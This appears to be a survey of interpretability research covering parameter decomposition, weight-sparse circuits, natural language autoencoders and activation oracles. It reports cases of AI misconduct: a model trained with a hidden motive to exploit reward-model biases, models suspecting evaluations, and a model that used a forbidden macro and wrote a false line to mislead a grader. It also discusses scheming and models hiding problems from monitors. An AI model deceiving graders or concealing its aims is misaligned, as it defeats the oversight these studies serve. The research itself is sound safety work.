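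Congruity was tested on 600 transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each used one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high for pairs with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, it was also much higher within the Pythia and GPT-2 families than between them, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. A researcher might therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to a large one.

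Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower bounds that relate the difference between two interpretations to how well the models' activations linearly predict each other. The upper bound grows with how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ. For a very short interpretation they may differ a lot, and similar activations then guarantee little. The method also requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter for the task, and for the language models that knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies. Two models can share an interpretation without anyone knowing what it is, so high congruity is not evidence for any particular algorithm.

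### What a passed test establishes

An algorithm that passes an interchange test is a permissible abstraction of the network. Under the chosen map, someone who treats the network as if it were running the algorithm will correctly predict its outputs for the kinds of inputs and swaps tested. Passing the test is stronger evidence than agreement on ordinary outputs, as the 52 rejected XOR formulas show, but other accounts of the mechanism may also be correct.

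Passing an intervention test shows functional recovery only if the test covers every input in the stated scope and the researcher lists every disagreement. Passing did show this for the XOR networks, but comparing outputs on the four possible inputs would have been enough. The swaps were meant to identify the mechanism, and several accounts of it passed. For a language model tested on samples, a score of 97% gives the size of the residual on those tests but not its contents.

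Failing the test is more decisive than passing it, but it rules out a narrower claim. If the output is 13 when it should be 12, those neurons do not hold a + b under that map. Other neurons might still hold it, or the same neurons might under another map. Because researchers can keep looking, a success is weaker evidence after a long search through flexible maps than when the researcher fixed a simple map in advance and it then worked on a new kind of input.

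## Explaining the weights: parameter decomposition and sparse training

Explanations that use flexible alignment maps or transcoders can contain mechanisms that the network lacks. Some researchers try to avoid this by building explanations from the network's own weights. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights of a trained network into simpler pieces that add up to the original. *Weight-sparse training* produces a new network with so few connections that people can read them directly.

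### Components that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ, that add up to it. A component can span several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, they expect a single component to hold that fact, even if the fact is spread over many neurons. Setting that component to zero should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

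Countless sets of components add up to θ, including a single component that contains everything. Braun and colleagues therefore train the components to satisfy three conditions:

- **Faithfulness.** The components must sum to the original weights. Training minimises the mean squared difference between θ and the sum.
- **Minimality.** Each input should need few components. The program estimates each component's influence on the output from gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the weights. It then runs the network again using only the sum of the k most influential components, and training penalises any difference from the original output.
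- **Simplicity.** Each component should span few layers and few directions. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, so it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. Training penalises active components whose matrices have higher rank.

Only the faithfulness condition concerns function. If the components sum exactly to the network's weights, together they compute what the network computes, by the same steps, on every input, including untested ones. This condition is stricter than behavioural fidelity. Minimality and simplicity are compression terms that Braun and colleagues derive from the minimum description length principle. They determine how the weights are divided and let a researcher explain each output with a few components. The method therefore serves functional recovery when all the components are kept, but an explanation that uses only the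 active ones is a compressed abstraction with a residual.

### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tested the method on a toy model of superposition, a small network that squeezes five inputs through two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per input. We can draw each column as an arrow in a plane. After training on data where most inputs are zero, the five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

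Suppose each arrow has a length of 1.2 and each entry of b is −0.45. If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, WᵀWx is 1.44 for the first output, about 0.44 for the outputs of the two neighbouring arrows, and about −1.16 for the other two. Adding b and applying the ReLU gives 0.99 for the first output and 0 for the rest. Replacing W with a matrix that keeps its first column and is zero elsewhere gives the same outputs after the ReLU, so this input needs only that column. The five matrices made this way, one for each column, have rank one and add up to W, which makes them good candidates for the network's mechanisms.

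The method found five components that closely matched these matrices. Their average cosine similarity to the true columns was 0.998, equivalent to an angle of less than 4°. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could have found at most two components, because W has only two rows.

The matching components were about 11% shorter than the true columns, although all the components still summed to W. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component contained small amounts of the others' mechanisms. This would still satisfy the faithfulness condition, because moving a piece from one component to another leaves the sum unchanged.

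They also decomposed a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second function.

### Random ablation

The original method is impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to choose a suitable k in advance, and gradients are often poor predictors of the effect of removing a component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems.

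This method splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be specified with only 1,536 numbers. Researchers may later need to group subcomponents that belong to the same mechanism. Small trained networks replace the earlier method's gradients and fixed k by predicting each subcomponent's *causal importance* g for a given input, from 0 if the subcomponent can be removed freely to 1 if it must stay intact.

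The program tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. The output should stay the same whichever numbers are drawn. A penalty on g keeps the predictors from assigning high importance to every subcomponent.

Partial, random ablation can reveal mistakes that complete ablation hides. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to an output and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so if we remove all the supposedly unimportant parts together, we could wrongly conclude that neither matters. If we instead multiply A by 0.9 and B by 0.2, with both multipliers chosen at random, the output changes by 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, which reveals the mistake.

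The new method recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy models, and in two harder ones where the original method struggled.

### A complete language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random ablations, they used an adversary that searches for the combination of multipliers that does the most damage. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 had some importance at any one token position.

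The subcomponents don't sum exactly to the weights, and the following figures exclude the remainder, Δ. In the last column, 8% means that a version predicts text about as well as the original model did after 8% of its training.

| What remains | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
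| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages look worse than the losses because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later. At a loss of 2.94, the model typically gives the correct next token about four fifths of the probability that the original model gives it. That is a respectable result with about 2% of the subcomponents in use, but the gap from the original is still substantial.

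The adversary had a larger effect. It changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, where 0 means no change. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to a search that long, but don't think complete robustness is desirable. As with the worst-case bounds for the max-finding network, a long enough search can make small effects add up when they would normally cancel.

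Other results suggest that the subcomponents reflect the network rather than the settings of the method. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time. By contrast, the number of features in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The decomposition initially also predicted text better than equally sparse transcoders, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objectives.

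The method also explains some attention patterns, which attribution graphs take as given. One pair of subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

### Larger models without the sum constraint

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, dropped the requirement that the components add up to the weights. Their components only have to reproduce each matrix's output on the training data, and features learned from the network's activations switch them on and off. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. As of late 2026, it appears to be the largest language model to have had all its attention and MLP matrices decomposed. They also decomposed single matrices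 in larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

To test whether the components were readable, they showed a language model four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for components found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method and 20% for guessing. A new method can be expected to do better than an older one in its inventors' own test, but the older method's score was so close to guessing that it suggests the method doesn't yet carry over to larger models.

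Cao and colleagues also used the components to edit the actual weights of GPT-2 small. Subtracting one pair of components made a known attention pattern much weaker.

Cao and colleagues reached larger models by dropping the term that tied their method to functional recovery. They show that a transcoder is a special case of the method, so the doubts about transcoders' faithfulness apply to it too. Their main experiments test readability and editing rather than how well the decomposed model predicts text, so the 67-million-parameter model is still the better evidence of how much performance a decomposition keeps.

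### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models on Python code at OpenAI instead of decomposing existing ones. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the share that could remain to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method removes connections from the network itself, whereas sparse autoencoders make a description of its activations sparse. When each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

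To isolate circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. A program then searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task. A node is roughly a single neuron or a single *channel*, one of the numbers that the network passes between its parts. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The program ablates all nodes outside the set by fixing each at its average activation over the training data. The remaining nodes must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

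One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP activates two neurons. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark.
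3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The four main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The same parts may do other things on other tasks, so the explanation covers only this task.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with all its nodes intact. Dense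 models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is much better evidence for this short explanation than success on the original task.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data. Removing a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

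If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones the same makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as challenging. Even in small models, researchers needed about a day's work to interpret each of three circuits chosen because they seemed simple.

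### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

A small circuit that does the task might still misrepresent the sparse model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size. Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program assembled a circuit with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, even though the model had no reason to learn this task. Choosing the right pronoun, a real task, took only about 10 nodes.

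In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. Many of the pruned circuits instead chose the opposite of the second name's gender and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on those sentences.

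Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude the same about sparse training. The experiments also set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their average values. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that they may be less faithful. In a reply, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore. This would expose circuits that work only because the effects of the discarded nodes happened to cancel out.

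In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao agrees that average ablation is a weak test and describes two stronger ones. One replaces a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation. The other, *causal scrubbing*, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before in both tests. Gao says that the strongest available metrics give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers have to use weaker ones. Existing explanations can still be partly true, since the bracket circuit predicted real errors. But because every method scores zero, the most demanding tests can't yet show which is better, and a misleading circuit can pass the weaker tests.

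### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Even a perfect explanation of a sparse model would describe a different network from the dense one that people use. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, so developers can't simply switch to them.

They propose linking a dense model to a sparse one with *bridges*, small networks that translate between the two models' activations. A bridge comes before each attention layer and each MLP. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

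They tried this on a four-layer dense model. In one sparse counterpart, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In another test, changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon also had the intended effect, but the effect was weaker.

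The bridges can therefore transfer some interventions, but two successes on simple tasks don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit. As with parasite features, a direction can change the answer without being the variable the network normally uses.

Gao concedes that training new models makes the technique harder to compare with methods for existing models, but guesses that extending it to existing models is tractable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train interpretable models from scratch a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues also suggest that sparse and dense models may share common patterns of computation, in which case circuits found in one would indicate what to look for in the other. The bracket mistake supports this, although different mechanisms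 can fail on the same inputs.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) provides more direct evidence by training a dense model further to make its attention sparse. In GPT-2, the important attention heads before and after this extra training overlapped only partly, and the match between individual attention connections was limited but reliably better than chance. If a model that starts from the dense weights reorganises its computation, a sparse model trained from scratch is less likely to match the dense model's computation. Researchers therefore have to treat a sparse circuit as a hypothesis about the dense model and test it there.

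Gao and colleagues hope to reduce the compute required by using bridges only for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. The sparse model would then have to match the dense one on far fewer inputs, but the explanation would hold only for inputs that someone thought to include.

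## Turning activations into text with natural language autoencoders

Someone still has to work out what a sparse circuit or a weight component means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is meant to save this work by describing an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related design and reported in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that its descriptions were often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text.

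### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation h in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short text about it. The *reconstructor* reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²,

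with every activation scaled to the same length. The reconstructor learns by comparing ĥ with h. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even though the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that breaks off partway and summarises what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Opus isn't given the activations, so the verbaliser starts out imitating Opus's guesses. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style.

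The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is still √0.3, or about 55%, of an activation's typical distance from the average. The text is thus a compressed abstraction of the activation with a sizeable residual. It is also short partly because the reconstructor, itself a large language model, supplies so much. The same was true of the one-variable algorithm that needed an eight-layer alignment map.

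### What the developers found

In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's text for the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. To test this, they rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked only about half the time.

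An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

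Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports the results of an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its trainers had taught it to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

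This result depended on the choice of layer. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so they did not reveal the motive. Two-thirds is also the depth Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their main quantitative tests. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read, and training NLAs for several layers takes a lot of compute. The main training of one NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

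The developers also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. This flagged 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The rate moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspecting a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. They treat the rate only as a relative measure. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged.

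### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false claims in NLA texts *confabulations*. To count them, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check every claim about each passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the passages supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. A confabulation rate of 35% to 75% that has circulated on forums appears to be the same result expressed as the share of unsupported claims, with themes at the low end and details at the high end. Nobody has measured the rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which is what people most want to learn from an NLA.

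The false claims were usually related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA generated the name of a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

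A claim can be false about the input and still be informative about the model. In the couplet example, one of the NLA's claims was that the text so far ended in "rabbit". It ended in "grab it", but the steering experiment suggests that the model was planning to write "rabbit". The confabulation rate would count this claim as an error, so it doesn't directly measure the rate of false claims about the model, which could be higher or lower.

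### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser swaps every "rabbit" with "tax" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but a person who reads the words in their usual sense learns something false.

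Current NLAs do not seem to rely heavily on such private codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. But a text in plain English can still be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by training one NLA from Claude's usual summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods.

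| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | True claims after warm start | True claims after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as true if another Claude model judges it true of the input passage. The two NLAs reconstruct the activations almost equally well, although one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training the ordinary NLA to reconstruct activations also made its claims less likely to be true, whereas in Anthropic's larger models the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

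Part of the reason may be that a few true words are enough to recover much of the activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA that learned only from the part of each summary about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor can evidently also learn to use false details as clues. In *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in an NLA's texts had no support in the input, but replacing them with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general topics lowered it by only 0.072.

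The same experiment added a reward for using names and numbers that appear in the input. The share of the NLA's names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12% to 42% with no loss of reconstruction, so much of the confabulation was unnecessary. But this reward only checks for matching strings, so it can make an NLA better at quoting the input without making its descriptions of what the model is doing more accurate.

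### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. Suppose an NLA outputs that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model uses this state to break bad news gently. The first clause only identifies the state, and the reconstructor may need nothing more. The second clause describes the state's role in producing the output. If deleting the second clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score provides no evidence for it. If the clause does improve the reconstruction, the score rises, but a false clause that moved the vector equally close to the target would raise the score by the same amount.

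They consider an explanation faithful when it gives a state the role that the state actually plays. Testing this requires an intervention whose result could contradict the explanation. Their standard is the Dallas experiment, in which swapping the Texas features for California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene, both on the couplet and on a prompt in which a user asks for an odd number while the system instructions reward even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence that the state influences the choice, but note that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also think the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions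 or a disposition towards certain answers, since all three would respond in the same way. Similarly, they argue that a state that appears to represent test awareness might only register how artificial a prompt looks, since such a state would also respond to more realistic wording.

Denamganaï's experiments support the distinction between identifying and explaining. A language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from alternatives with one or two details changed. Gains are measured as a share of the distance from a baseline with shuffled evidence to a perfect ranking, so a rise from 50% to 56% would count as a gain of 12%. The judge gained 12% from reading the NLA's texts for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% from reading the conversation itself. When the alternatives described different conversations, judges that relied on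 the Qwen NLA gained 58% to 74%.

A second test concerned the model's own processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, which classifies an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, could detect this. The information was therefore in the activation, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint.

### Hypotheses and validation

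The developers do not claim that reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses, which researchers then test with other methods that often take more resources. Anthropic advises reading the texts for themes, not for single claims. NLAs help in forming hypotheses because researchers don't have to think of the right question first. For example, they probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether the model had misidentified an English-speaking user as Russian.

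Šekrst and Geld object that researchers can check a claim about a rhyme but have no independent record of whether a model is hiding a goal, so this advice is least useful where it is most needed. I think this goes slightly too far, because a claim about a hidden goal can still predict the result of an intervention. During one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA's texts described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. A researcher could edit that description, steer with the difference and see whether the false line disappears. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check. They would mark a clause as unverified if editing it doesn't change the reconstruction, and test it by steering if it does. Because steering was unreliable for the couplet, however, a failed test would be only weak evidence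 against a clause.

They would also report identifying and characterising clauses separately, publish the confabulation rate and require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. It makes more sense to base trust in a claim on whether someone has validated it than on how complicated the tool is. Some people prefer to trust complicated tools less, and a linear probe can't invent a Korean chronicle. But simple tools also support false conclusions, as the parasite features found with linear maps showed, and people rely on very complicated systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because others have checked the results. Complexity is a reason for caution mainly when nobody has done such checks.

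### Activation oracles and other trained readers

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives activations and a question, then answers the question in words. It learns from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which words came just before the activation. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes an oracle that could extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without ever stating it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the secret word for most of the models it tested, by giving an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model.

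A researcher can ask an oracle about a particular property, but the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confident but false ones when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from *text inversion*, in which the oracle decodes the words near the activation and paraphrases them without reading any deeper state. In Denamganaï's comparison, an oracle's answer to a general request gave the judge a gain of 19%, so it did not close the gap either.

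Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, explicitly aim for text inversion. Their system tries to reconstruct the original passage from one activation, and they train it by rewarding reconstructions that keep the gist, details, names and numbers. In their test, a separate model answers questions using only the reconstructed passage. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the system scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded this test, which may have inflated the score. But in a separate test on clinical summaries, the system also invented patients' names far less often than oracles did. Even a perfect version would recover only the text the model was given, without showing how the model used it.

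*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants on tasks that require some understanding of a network's internals. Its example is the *Predictive Concept Decoder*, in which an encoder compresses activations into a few active concepts, and a decoder must predict the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. People can inspect the concepts and ask the decoder questions.

| Method | What earns a high score | What the score leaves open |
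|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Rebuilding the activation from the text | Whether the text is true |
| Zhao and colleagues' system | Recovering the content of the input | What the model does with the input |
| Activation oracle | Answering questions with known answers | Whether it can answer questions that nobody else can |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Predicting the model's behaviour | Whether the model uses the same concepts |

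A score for reconstruction rewards compression. The NLA scores best by using its limited words to describe whatever accounts for the most variance, which may be why the texts never mentioned the influence of a hint. A score for predicting behaviour rewards capturing how inputs relate to outputs, so even a faint signal is worth keeping if it affects what the model does. An explanation can score well on either measure without identifying the right mechanism, since a concept can predict an answer without helping to cause it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions. An assistant that relied on a mere correlate would then score worse whenever changing that correlate left the model's answer unchanged.

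## Which goal serves safety better

In early December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave opposite advice about what interpretability should aim for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now worked on whatever seemed most useful for safety. A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave his personal opinion.

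The ambitious and pragmatic positions correspond only roughly to functional recovery and compressed abstraction. Ambitious researchers want functional recovery in a form people can understand. Pragmatic researchers are content with compressed abstractions, and also with tools that explain nothing, such as a classifier that flags dangerous requests.

### What complete understanding would offer

Gao compares interpretability to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs, or use a debugger, which pauses the program and shows its state. Each printed value gives only a few bits of information, so the programmer may stay confused or mistaken for a long time. With a debugger, the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a similar gain from mechanistic understanding, especially when behaviour can't distinguish two hypotheses. For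 example, an aligned model and one that is scheming (hiding its real aims from its developers) may give the same answers.

The debugger analogy is better at explaining why success would be useful than at showing that success is likely. A debugger is useful because someone wrote the program in a readable language. Researchers can already pause a network and inspect every activation, but they have no readable program to compare the activations with.

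Gao's other argument is about future models, which will probably look very different from current ones. Someone who gets broken software to run by changing settings at random has no idea when it will break again. Developers have a similar problem if they don't know why a safety method works. Knowing why gives them a better chance of foreseeing which changes to a model would defeat it.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares a well-known 2022 circuit with OpenAI's specially trained weight-sparse models. The 2022 circuit, which completes a sentence with the right name, contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

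PIRAMID, a research division of Principles of Intelligence, has the slightly different aim of making AI systems transparent enough to support "high-confidence, faithful statements about their internal computations". Its researchers worry that an explanation that merely correlates with behaviour may fail when a model is trained further or learns a hidden strategy. They think complete reverse engineering is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but is a useful stand-in for the transparency they want.

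PIRAMID's researchers don't plan to account for every weight either. They borrow from statistical physics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the path of each molecule. Their explanations would therefore be compressed abstractions, but the researchers would also have to justify what they treat as noise. To test their tools, they are building artificial datasets whose structure they know in advance, so they can compare the results with the right answer. Nobody had a right answer to compare with for most of the methods in the earlier sections.

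### Too much detail for one person

In a comment on Gao's essay, one reader objected that no human could fully understand a large model, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and a person can't hold it all in mind. Requiring only that the person can answer any particular question, given enough time, doesn't avoid the problem. To be certain of an answer, the person must still show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which means accounting for all the detail.

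We could also settle for a well-supported but uncertain answer. In that case, the reader saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. Even this weaker goal is hard because of *self-repair*. When a researcher ablates one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so that part seems less important than it was.

The objection is convincing about human understanding, but functional recovery doesn't always require a person to grasp the detail. A program checked the max-finding proofs, and ARC accepts explanations that nobody can read. Such a method might show that a model is safe without giving anyone the insight Gao expects from a debugger.

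Another reader defended the ambitious position by arguing that developers who train a model until a warning sign disappears may reward it for hiding the problem. Partial methods may therefore become less useful the more developers rely on them. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly, and a more complete explanation might also be harder to evade. This is a good reason to keep working on ambitious methods, although the reader offered it as a hope and cited no case where it had happened.

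### Judging methods by what they can do

Google DeepMind's researchers want to measure progress by *proxy tasks*, tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. For example, an auditing game like the one with Claude Haiku 3.5 can serve as a proxy for discovering hidden aims in future AI systems. The team also welcomes research driven by curiosity, but it should eventually lead to a prediction that could turn out false. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising.

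This advice came partly from experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Afterwards, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew what a smaller error would make possible. SAEs also continued to leave substantial errors, and larger ones captured new concepts that smaller ones had missed.

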